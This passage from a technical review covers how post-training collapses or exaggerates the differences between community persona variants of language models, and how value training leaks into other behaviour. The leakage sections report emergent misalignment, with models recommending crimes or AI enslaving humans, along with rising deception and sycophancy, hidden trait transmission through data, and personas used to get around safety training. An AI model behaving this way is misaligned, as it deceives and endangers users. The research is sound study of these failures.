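When a variant ignores part of its configuration, it tends to give the answer the base model would have given. If many variants do this, their answers converge. Pretraining could be the cause, if the text contained little from the communities in question. Post-training could also be the cause, because it rewards the model for answering as one character, a helpful assistant. Or the variants could assign different probabilities to the possible answers, but the method of choosing an answer hides the difference.

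The cause matters because it determines the remedy. A developer can easily change how a model samples its answers, but undoing post-training takes more training or a different starting model. If pretraining is the cause, somebody has to collect text from the communities. Persona studies that test only post-trained models can't separate these causes, because pretraining, post-training and sampling all affect every answer.

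### Sampling can hide differences

A sampling rule turns a model's probabilities into an answer. At temperature zero, the model always outputs the most likely option. Suppose the variant for community A says yes with 65% probability and the variant for community B with 55%. At temperature zero both always say yes, so the sampling rule alone causes a complete collapse of the difference between them. If the probabilities are 90% and 20%, the same rule exaggerates the difference into a caricature, in which A always says yes and B never does. On survey questions, researchers can avoid both effects by reading the probabilities directly.

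Longer replies can be alike even when the sampling rule allows variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. They measured similarity by the cosine between the replies' embeddings. Across the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between replies from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

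Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that such figures exaggerate the sameness. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures only with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues compared replies that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains unexplained.

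Neither study measured how similar people's replies would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the replies compared it to a river, but people have used that metaphor since antiquity.

Changing the sampling rule has helped little. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a rule intended to increase variety, and 61.2% of pairs still exceeded 0.8. This is weak evidence about sampling in general, because Schaeffer and colleagues point to human ratings in which min-p produced no more variety than ordinary sampling. But *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing the temperature could not restore variety lost in training.

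Changing the request works better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to list several possible replies with a probability for each, instead of giving just one. The benefit may come from asking for many replies rather than from the stated probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers to simple questions when the prompt only asked for up to 100 of them, and 87.2% with a verbalized-sampling prompt. Llama 8B covered 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with verbalized sampling. A model's weights can therefore still contain answers that it rarely gives in a single reply.

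### What the reward objective does to two communities

Reinforcement learning can make the model's probabilities themselves converge. In the usual version, the developer rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. If π is the trained model's distribution over answers y and π_ref the reference model's, training maximises

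E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

To find the optimum, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*),

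an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses. The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum, and for any two answers

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

A reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, when β = 1, and by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, when β = 0.1. Only the ratio of the gap to β matters, so a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.1 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at β = 1.

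Reinforcement learning can shrink the differences between communities (collapse) or exaggerate them (caricature), depending on whether the reward takes the community into account. Suppose that before this training, persona prompts make the model say yes exactly as often as each community does, 90% of the time for A and 20% for B. The table shows the optimum after training with a reward gap of 1.

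| Reward | β | Variant A says yes | Variant B says yes | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Favours yes for everybody | 1 | 96% | 40% | 0.79 |
| Favours yes for everybody | 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Favours each community's majority | 1 | 96% | 8% | 1.25 |
| Favours each community's majority | 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 1.43 |

Strong optimisation erases the difference between the variants if raters judge every reply by the same standard, whatever the persona, and exaggerates it if they reward staying in character. Post-training that includes both kinds of reward could produce the mixture that Xiao and colleagues found, in which models exaggerated the traits named in the prompt and varied too little elsewhere. This is only a possible explanation, because they didn't compare their models before and after post-training.

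### Would a different penalty prevent collapse?

The KL divergence changes when its two distributions are swapped, and many researchers blame collapse on the order used in the formula above, known as reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes this argument and calls the opposite order, forward KL, the ideal solution. Forward KL penalises a model for neglecting any answer that the target includes.

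GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) disagree in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They point out that the reward, the reference model and the strength of the KL penalty (β) jointly define the distribution that training aims for. With a weak penalty, or with equal rewards for several correct answers, this target is usually concentrated on a few answers, whether the penalty uses forward or reverse KL, so even an algorithm that optimises the objective perfectly will collapse. Under reverse KL, equally rewarded answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, so a good answer that was rare compared with another remains so after training.

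The direction of the penalty affects how severe the collapse is. If two answers start at 50% each, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, reverse KL leaves the less rewarded answer with a probability of about 0.005%. For a forward penalty, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an optimum in which each answer's probability is βπ_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The less rewarded answer then keeps about 5%, roughly a thousand times as much as under reverse KL but still far below its original 50%.

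*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a more reassuring proof that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, but this is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. An answer with a probability of 0.005% would appear in only about one in 40 experiments of 500 replies each.

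GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that every high-reward answer gets substantial probability. They report more variety and better performance in language models with either direction of the penalty. But variety isn't enough for a community's variant, which should give each answer as often as the community's members do. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an objective that makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward. If the developer set each answer's reward to the share of the community that gives it, this objective would in principle reproduce those shares.

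### Raters' preference for familiar text

The reward gaps come from people's ratings, directly or through a reward model. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters' systematic preference for familiar text is a major cause of collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises their evidence as showing that raters tend to prefer the answer to which a pretrained model assigns a higher probability, even when two answers are equally correct. A reward model that learned the ratings perfectly would learn this preference too, and collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

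The preference for familiar replies strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Suppose the reward for a reply includes a familiarity bonus of a × log π_ref(y). In the formula for the optimum, this bonus raises every reference probability to the power 1 + a/β. If a/β = 5, two equally good replies that started at 60% and 40% end at 92% and 8%.

Raters from outside a small religious community may find its reasoning strange and mark it down even when the prompt asks for it. Training on their ratings would then pull the value configuration meant for that community towards answers the raters find familiar. The experiments described here used a model's probabilities to measure familiarity and didn't compare communities, so they don't show how strong this effect is.

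Reward models can also give different scores to replies that people consider equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings per reply and found that reward model scores matched the average rating less closely when replies were of similar quality or when raters disagreed. At β = 0.1, a spurious score gap of only 0.5 would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring reply over the other by 148.

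### The same models before and after post-training

The theory predicts that variety falls during post-training, and studies of models whose intermediate versions are public support this. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning. The variety of its replies fell at every stage on two sets of prompts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. Depending on the model and data, it can leave a model too varied, or it can correct too much or too little variety.

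Those results concern variety within one prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) studies something closer to separation: in-context steerability, a model's ability to use new information in its prompt to override what it would otherwise expect. The paper distinguishes this from using examples to bring out a skill the model already has, such as translation.

Their tests came from more than 40 data sources and included opinions, preferences, creative text and random draws. In a typical test, the model was given several of one person's answers and had to predict the next. They compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned (post-trained) versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. To make the comparison fair, they tried three prompt formats on the instruction-tuned models and kept the best result.

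Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning trains for. On eight ordinary capability tests, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The models could still learn from examples in the prompt, but they became worse at adapting to a particular person or distribution.

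When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, instruction tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%. But the probability it typically gave to the person's actual answer fell from 22% to less than 2%, and the average error in its confidence rose from 1.5 to 22 percentage points. Post-training hardly affected which option the model ranked first but made it far too certain, so a test that records only the top answer would miss most of the damage.

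### Training a model to cover a distribution

The Spectrum Tuning method trains a pretrained model for one pass over about 39,000 sequences. Each sequence contains a task description followed by many examples from the same person or distribution, in random order. The model learns only from predicting the outputs. It has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. For later outputs, it does best by adjusting to the examples it has already seen. A fifth of the sequences have no description, so the model has to rely on the examples alone.

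The table gives averages over the three model families. Loss is relative to Spectrum Tuning, and divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distribution, which is usually the distribution of people's answers. The last column counts the different valid answers a model gave in 100 attempts at each of 22 tasks, such as generating items of a given kind. For each task, the model was given a description and three examples.

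| Model | Loss on multiple-choice tasks | Divergence | Different valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.19 | 0.083 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 2.62 | 0.228 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the pretrained model | 1.00 | 0.069 | 49.2 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the instruction-tuned model | 1.08 | 0.069 | 45.2 |

Spectrum Tuning improves on instruction-tuned models mostly by preserving what pretraining provided. On held-out multiple-choice tasks, it matched the pretrained models' accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and did worse in 2. Its clearest advantage came when prompts contained a description but no examples, where pretrained models mostly gave invalid answers. There, the Spectrum-Tuned version of Gemma produced 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 for the instruction-tuned version.

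Training data mattered even when the method stayed the same. When Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 3,900 sequences of ordinary capability tasks, which mostly have one right answer, the average divergence rose from 0.083 to 0.111. With the same number of sequences from their own collection, it was 0.086. This supports the idea that training on questions with one right answer makes models overconfident on questions without one.

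### A direction for the default character

Pretraining still determines which characters a model can play and what it associates with them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined this by prompting Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations over each role's replies, separately for replies that adopted the role fully and those that did so only partly, so one role could give two vectors. Each model yielded between 377 and 463 vectors, and between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among them.

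The main dimension ran from fantastical or unconventional characters to professional ones such as analysts and reviewers. The models' default character was almost at the professional end but near the middle of the other dimensions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default character minus the average over all fully played roles. This direction was close to the main dimension in all three models.

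Steering along the axis changed how readily the models took on roles. In one example, Qwen was prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After slight steering away from the default end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical language, so moving away from the default character isn't the same as moving towards a particular community.

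Lu and colleagues also applied the axis to pretrained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Since these models don't hold conversations, they had them complete sentences about their job or personality. When steered towards the assistant end, the models described helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and religious or spiritual purposes significantly less often. Post-training therefore seems to build the default character from associations that pretraining had already formed.

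If the model's default character inherits a distance from religion, a variant for a religious community may need a stronger configuration than one for a secular professional community. This is untested, because Lu and colleagues studied roles and sentence completions rather than the values of real believers.

### Drift over a conversation

A variant's position on this axis can change from one message to the next. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their default character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature.

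The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where a model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore depended more on the latest message than on its own previous position. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models near the default character.

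These models had no persona prompt, so the experiment shows how the default character drifts, not how a community's variant does. If variants respond to messages the same way, a variant could answer in character about grief and then return to the default for a practical question about funeral arrangements, even though the community's values apply to both. The decline in instruction-following over long conversations, described earlier, could add to this effect. Researchers could test this by asking a variant the same value questions after different kinds of messages and comparing its fidelity to the community's values.

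Developers may also hold the model near its default on purpose. Lu and colleagues propose activation capping, which replaces a layer's activations h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis and τ a minimum position on it. If h is already above the minimum, nothing changes. Applied to several layers at once, capping reduced harmful replies to prompts that misuse personas by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four capability tests. Those tests didn't measure fidelity to a legitimate persona, and a minimum strict enough to block a harmful character could also restrain a community's variant.

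### Strengthening the system prompt

A developer can also push the other way, without any training. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, run the model twice for every token, once with the persona's system prompt and once with a default prompt such as one about being a helpful assistant. Each run gives a list of logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The method, a form of contrastive decoding, then samples from

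softmax(z_persona + α(z_persona − z_default)),

where softmax is that conversion and α sets the strength. With α = 0, this is ordinary prompting. A larger α favours tokens that the persona prompt made likelier and suppresses those that the default prompt made likelier.

In the running example, the two variants answer yes 65% and 45% of the time, while their communities answer yes 90% and 20% of the time. Suppose the model answers yes 55% of the time under the default prompt. At α = 1, the variants move to 74% and 35%, and their separation rises from 0.29 to 0.55. At α = 2, they reach 81% and 27%, with a separation of 0.78. At α = 5, the separation is 1.20, which exaggerates the difference between the communities. The method multiplies the prompt's existing effect, so it does nothing if the prompt has no effect and makes things worse if the prompt pushes in the wrong direction.

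Dong and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two of which are shown in the table. Steerability, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how far a single persona statement can shift the model's positions on 32 dimensions of personality, politics, ethics and risk. The mathematics columns show accuracy when the model plays a strong or a weak student. The last column shows how often a specialist assistant accepts questions within its field.

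| Model | α | Steerability | Rules followed | Maths, strong student | Maths, weak student | Relevant questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0 | 0.69 | 66.9% | 92.5% | 91.0% | 88.8% |
| | 1 | 0.76 | 68.0% | 90.0% | 31.5% | 83.8% |
| | 2 | 0.80 | 61.0% | 75.5% | 11.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.76 | 71.8% | 83.5% | 43.0% | 98.9% |
| | 1 | 0.82 | 80.3% | 75.5% | 12.5% | 72.5% |
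| | 2 | 0.87 | 76.7% | 65.5% | 12.5% | 43.9% |

Steerability rose for all five models. With ordinary prompting, Qwen solved almost as many problems when playing a weak student as when playing a strong one. Contrastive decoding separated the two clearly, but the strong student also got worse. Dong and colleagues write that acceptance of relevant questions stays stable or increases, but their main results show it falling, by more than half for Llama at α = 2. Contrasting the persona with a prompt that describes the unwanted behaviour worked better, and kept Llama's acceptance at 97.1% for the same α.

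The method roughly doubles the computation per reply and requires access to the logits, which many commercial services don't provide in full. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with values of α between 0.5 and 1, but finding the best value for a community would require its members' answers, since higher steerability doesn't guarantee higher fidelity.

### How much of the collapse can be undone

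The damage from post-training seems largely reversible in models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned models, divergence fell as low as it did when they started from pretrained models, and the loss on multiple-choice tasks closed about 95% of the gap. Instruction tuning had therefore not erased the information needed to model different people, or at least a fairly small amount of training could restore it. Contrastive decoding also suggests that the information remains, because it makes personas more distinct without adding any information about them.

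Reversing the damage may undo some of the benefits of post-training. Spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard capability tests, and often missed specific requirements such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best reply and matching a distribution may conflict so fundamentally that developers need a separate model for each. One model could then estimate how a community's members would answer, and another could write the advice, as in Modular Pluralism. This would also require access to suitable weights, and companies often don't release the pretrained versions of their proprietary models.

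Neither Spectrum Tuning nor a stronger prompt can supply a small community's reasoning if the model hardly saw it in pretraining, and the Spectrum Tuning results don't show how well the method works for such communities. Even pretrained models didn't match survey distributions exactly.

Repeating the persona studies on a model such as OLMo-2, whose versions from each training stage are available, could help separate the causes. Researchers would give every version the same personas and examples, read the answer probabilities directly to exclude sampling effects, and calculate the separation between variants at each stage. If the variants were already close together after pretraining, the developer would need more data from the communities. If they converged only later, changing the rewards or applying something like Spectrum Tuning would be the better remedy.

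## Side effects outside the intended values

Spectrum Tuning restored much of the variety that post-training had removed, but it made models worse at following exact instructions. Other ways of installing a value configuration can also have unwanted effects. For example, two variants can reproduce their communities' survey answers perfectly, and so be fully separated, even though one has become less honest and the other has started helping with dangerous requests.

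### Measuring leakage

Leakage, as used here, is a change in a behaviour that the developer didn't mean to change. If s_k is the rate at which a model shows behaviour k, such as refusing dangerous requests, then variant a's leakage on k is

L_k(a) = s_k(variant a) − s_k(base model).

Leakage can occur in a single variant, unlike interference, which requires a second configuration that makes the first one less faithful. In the running example, suppose the variants for A and B match their communities exactly, with no interference. If both now answer factual questions honestly 85% of the time instead of 95%, each has a leakage of −10 points. The other measures don't capture this drop because the survey had no questions about honesty.

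Fine-tuning can change a model somewhat regardless of the data, so a before-and-after comparison needs a control. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model refused 87.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 78.6% after fine-tuning on harmless data and 62.3% after fine-tuning on harmful data. Fine-tuning itself might account for 8.5 points of the 24.8-point drop, although the test was small enough for that part to be noise. The other 16.3 points come from the content of the harmful data. For a value configuration, a suitable control is an adapter trained on the same questions with ordinary assistant answers.

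### Narrow training, broad change

The best-known case of leakage is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026, first released in 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended crimes or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

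The rate depends on the questions and the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the researchers selected those eight questions and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions they registered in advance. On the selected questions, GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models were hardly affected.

Training on the same insecure code didn't produce the broad change when the user in the training data asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns the assistant's apparent intent as well as the task. They also cite work in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure, and in which a little harmless training afterwards greatly reduced it. Stopping training early is less promising, because the narrow skill and the broad change developed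 together.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight bad behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If a behaviour's rate rises from r to r′, their score is

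Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r),

the share of the possible increase that actually happened. A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5.

| Model | Average Δ | Δ for deception | Change in capability, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
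| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Size had no clear effect here, although several earlier studies found larger models more susceptible. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the adapters' limited influence rather than resistance to side effects, because in 48 of the model's 64 layers they couldn't reach the part that combines information across the text. A model that adapters barely influence might also be hard to give a value configuration.

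A single misalignment rate can miss large changes. On average across the eight models, the insecure-code data produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18 on this scale. A developer who tested a variant with only those questions would have missed this increase.

Some researchers doubt how robust the phenomenon is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. When they controlled for response length, the rapid recovery that others had reported after a little good training largely disappeared.

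Most value configurations don't involve training on sabotage. Domingues and colleagues also trained control adapters on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no leakage. The danger is greater when a community's material resembles the harmful datasets. Betley and colleagues report misalignment rates of up to 40% in models that other teams trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. A community that prefers folk remedies to medicine could supply very similar text. If apparent intent is what matters, having the assistant explain what members believe and why, instead of presenting the remedy as fact, might help, but nobody seems to have tested this.

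Text that looks harmless can pass traits from the model that wrote it to a model trained on it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, training on number sequences from a misaligned model caused misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Developers who use another model to write a small community's training examples should therefore check that model's traits as well as the examples.

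### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to monitor and control such changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, explains that their method needs only a written description of a trait, from which it automatically builds a steering vector of the kind described earlier. To check a new variant for the trait, a developer can run it and the base model on the same prompts and calculate

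(h̄_variant − h̄_base)·v,

where h̄ is a model's average activation and v the persona vector. A positive value suggests that the trait has become stronger.

Some leakage may be predictable before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test prompts before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to those prompts would be afterwards.

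Researchers have used such directions to reduce leakage in several ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Correcting a model after training was less effective. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the misalignment rate of Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7%, and steering the model towards honesty lowered it to 20–25%.

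A third method, preventative steering, adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning is less likely to build it into the weights. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. As they changed the steering strength, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, varied by at most 2.1 points, but safety varied much more.

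Steering against hallucination (making up facts) reduced the success rate of attacks designed to obtain harmful answers from 61% to 22% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 6% on Qwen2.5-14B. The trait itself remained at 70% or above. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Qwen2.5-14B, results on one safety test did not change, results on another improved, and on a third, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Steering to reduce one side effect can therefore cause another, though each result comes from a single training run.

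### Values that move together

These experiments trained in or removed bad traits, but training a good value also has side effects. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) had a model label the values in each answer from existing collections of paired answers. For each of 15 values, such as honesty, privacy and humour, they selected the pairs in which only one answer expressed the value, then trained models to prefer that answer. They did this with eight versions of three models with 8 to 13 billion parameters.

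Models trained on one value also expressed related values more, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer. All 15 values made the models' language more humanlike, and the models became more validating and sycophantic.

The training pairs may explain part of this, because an answer that expresses empathy probably differs from its partner in other ways too, such as agreeing more with the user. The labels were also imperfect. Human checkers confirmed the intended value in about 77% of examples on average, but in only 38% for empathy. Training on a community's data could have similar side effects if its members' favourite answers were also the most flattering ones.

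### Training on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied groups of people instead of named values in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender from a model without safety training. Participants rated the answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives rated answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, as did Black participants compared with White participants.

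The team then trained seven uncensored models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings separately. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White rather than Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046.

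In Ali and colleagues' experiments, training on ratings of one quality also improved the other. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.146, judging by the differences they report. Training on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.083 from training on emotional awareness directly. The choice of group had no significant effect on the quality its ratings didn't cover. Ali and colleagues conclude that groups' preferences can be trained in without unintended shifts elsewhere, but their results suggest only that these shifts are about the same size whichever group supplies the ratings.

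They also compared ways of handling disagreement, since raters differed on about 85% of the answers.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues infer that disagreement carries a useful signal and that including more perspectives improves safety. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it reduces each answer's ratings to a single number and discards the disagreement. Majority voting may have done badly simply because, with about three raters per answer and five possible ratings, there was often no majority and the researchers broke ties at random. Requiring full agreement left much less data. The benefit seems to come from using all the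 available information about how toxic people found an answer.

The experiment also doesn't measure how accurately each model represents its group's values. A model trained on men's ratings could represent men accurately and still score worse, because GPT-4o-mini applies the same standard of toxicity to every group's model.

### Prompts and human rights

Prompts can shift a model's positions further than these training runs did. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and translated them into seven other languages. Eleven models responded in free text, and GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). The team then added a prompt telling the model to be a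 staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority.

In English, switching between the two prompts moved the average rating by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 with no prompt, one of the lowest ratings, but nearly 5 when told to defend government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same prompt. It resisted the prompt more in English than in Romanian or Chinese, which may mean that its safety training carried over poorly to other languages.

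The prompts asked for these shifts in extreme terms, so they aren't leakage. The differences between languages with no prompt are closer to leakage, because translating a scenario shouldn't change the model's answer. Most models endorsed restrictions significantly more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, a much older model, scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Machine translation may have added some error, particularly in Zulu. Samway and colleagues ran the models in 2025, so the figures don't describe the newest ones. Still, a developer who serves a community in its own language should test its variant in that language.

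### Does a persona make a model less accurate?

Training on group ratings seems to have had little effect on general knowledge. Ali and colleagues gave each model 1,000 MMLU questions. Llama-3-8B scored 56.9% before training and between 54.2% and 57.5% after training on the different groups' ratings. Qwen3-14B also started at 56.9% and rose to between 57.5% and 61.4%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

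Persona prompts carry a different risk, because they can lead a model to imitate a person's mistakes. When Dong and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to play a weak student instead of a strong one, it solved only about half as many mathematics problems. Those mistakes were intended, but a community profile that mentions little schooling could also make a model less accurate when someone wants correct advice about a loan. A developer can try to prevent this by telling the model to apply the community's values while using all its own knowledge, and can check the result by testing it on ordinary questions with and without the profile. The results above come from older or fairly small models, and they don't show how much accuracy a 2026 frontier model loses under a community's persona prompt.

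### The case for a common floor

One response to leakage is to set a floor, meaning a minimum standard of honesty and safety that every variant must meet. The developer then looks for the configuration with the lowest error E_a that also satisfies

s_k(variant a) ≥ t_k

for every behaviour k in the floor, where t_k is the minimum rate.

People need accurate facts, such as the safe dose of a medicine, whatever their community values. Advice can also harm people outside the community, who had no say in the model's configuration. Without minimum standards for every configuration, anyone could get around a model's safety training by inventing a community whose values allow what the model normally refuses.

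The main objection is that the floor is itself a value choice. People's judgements of harm vary with culture. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), 1,416 people rated harmful content, and their severity ratings were associated with cultural value scores even after controlling for ethnicity, age and gender. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) warns that optimising safety for the crowd's collective judgement can miss some groups' preferences. A floor based on an average would therefore suit some communities better than others.

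A floor also limits how closely a variant can match its community. If 30% of the community would give an answer that the floor forbids, a variant that never gives it has an error of at least 0.30 on that question. Reporting these questions separately would let the community see where the developer overruled it.

Keeping the floor narrow weakens the objection without removing it. For example, communities disagree about whether a family should tell a dying relative the diagnosis. A floor could require the model to tell its user the truth about the illness, but let the community's values determine what to tell the relative. But somebody still has to decide what the floor covers. Ali and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't decide alone, and that technical experts should support democratic participation instead of replacing it.

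### Does a floor hold across many variants?

*When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It gave models harmful personas and then trained them on a shared set of "global citizenship" values. The table gives harmfulness, with faithfulness to the persona in brackets.

| Model | Persona ignored | Harmful persona | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
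| Gemma3-4B | 0.11 (0.40) | 0.62 (0.81) | 0.37 (0.73) | 0.37 (0.74) |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.08 (0.36) | 0.65 (0.82) | 0.39 (0.77) | 0.36 (0.73) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.05 (0.14) | 0.57 (0.79) | 0.25 (0.67) | 0.18 (0.56) |

The training roughly halved the harm, but the models remained three to five times as harmful as they were without a persona. Llama became the least harmful and also lost the most faithfulness. Losing some faithfulness to a harmful persona is desirable, but the table doesn't show whether the training would also reduce faithfulness to legitimate personas.

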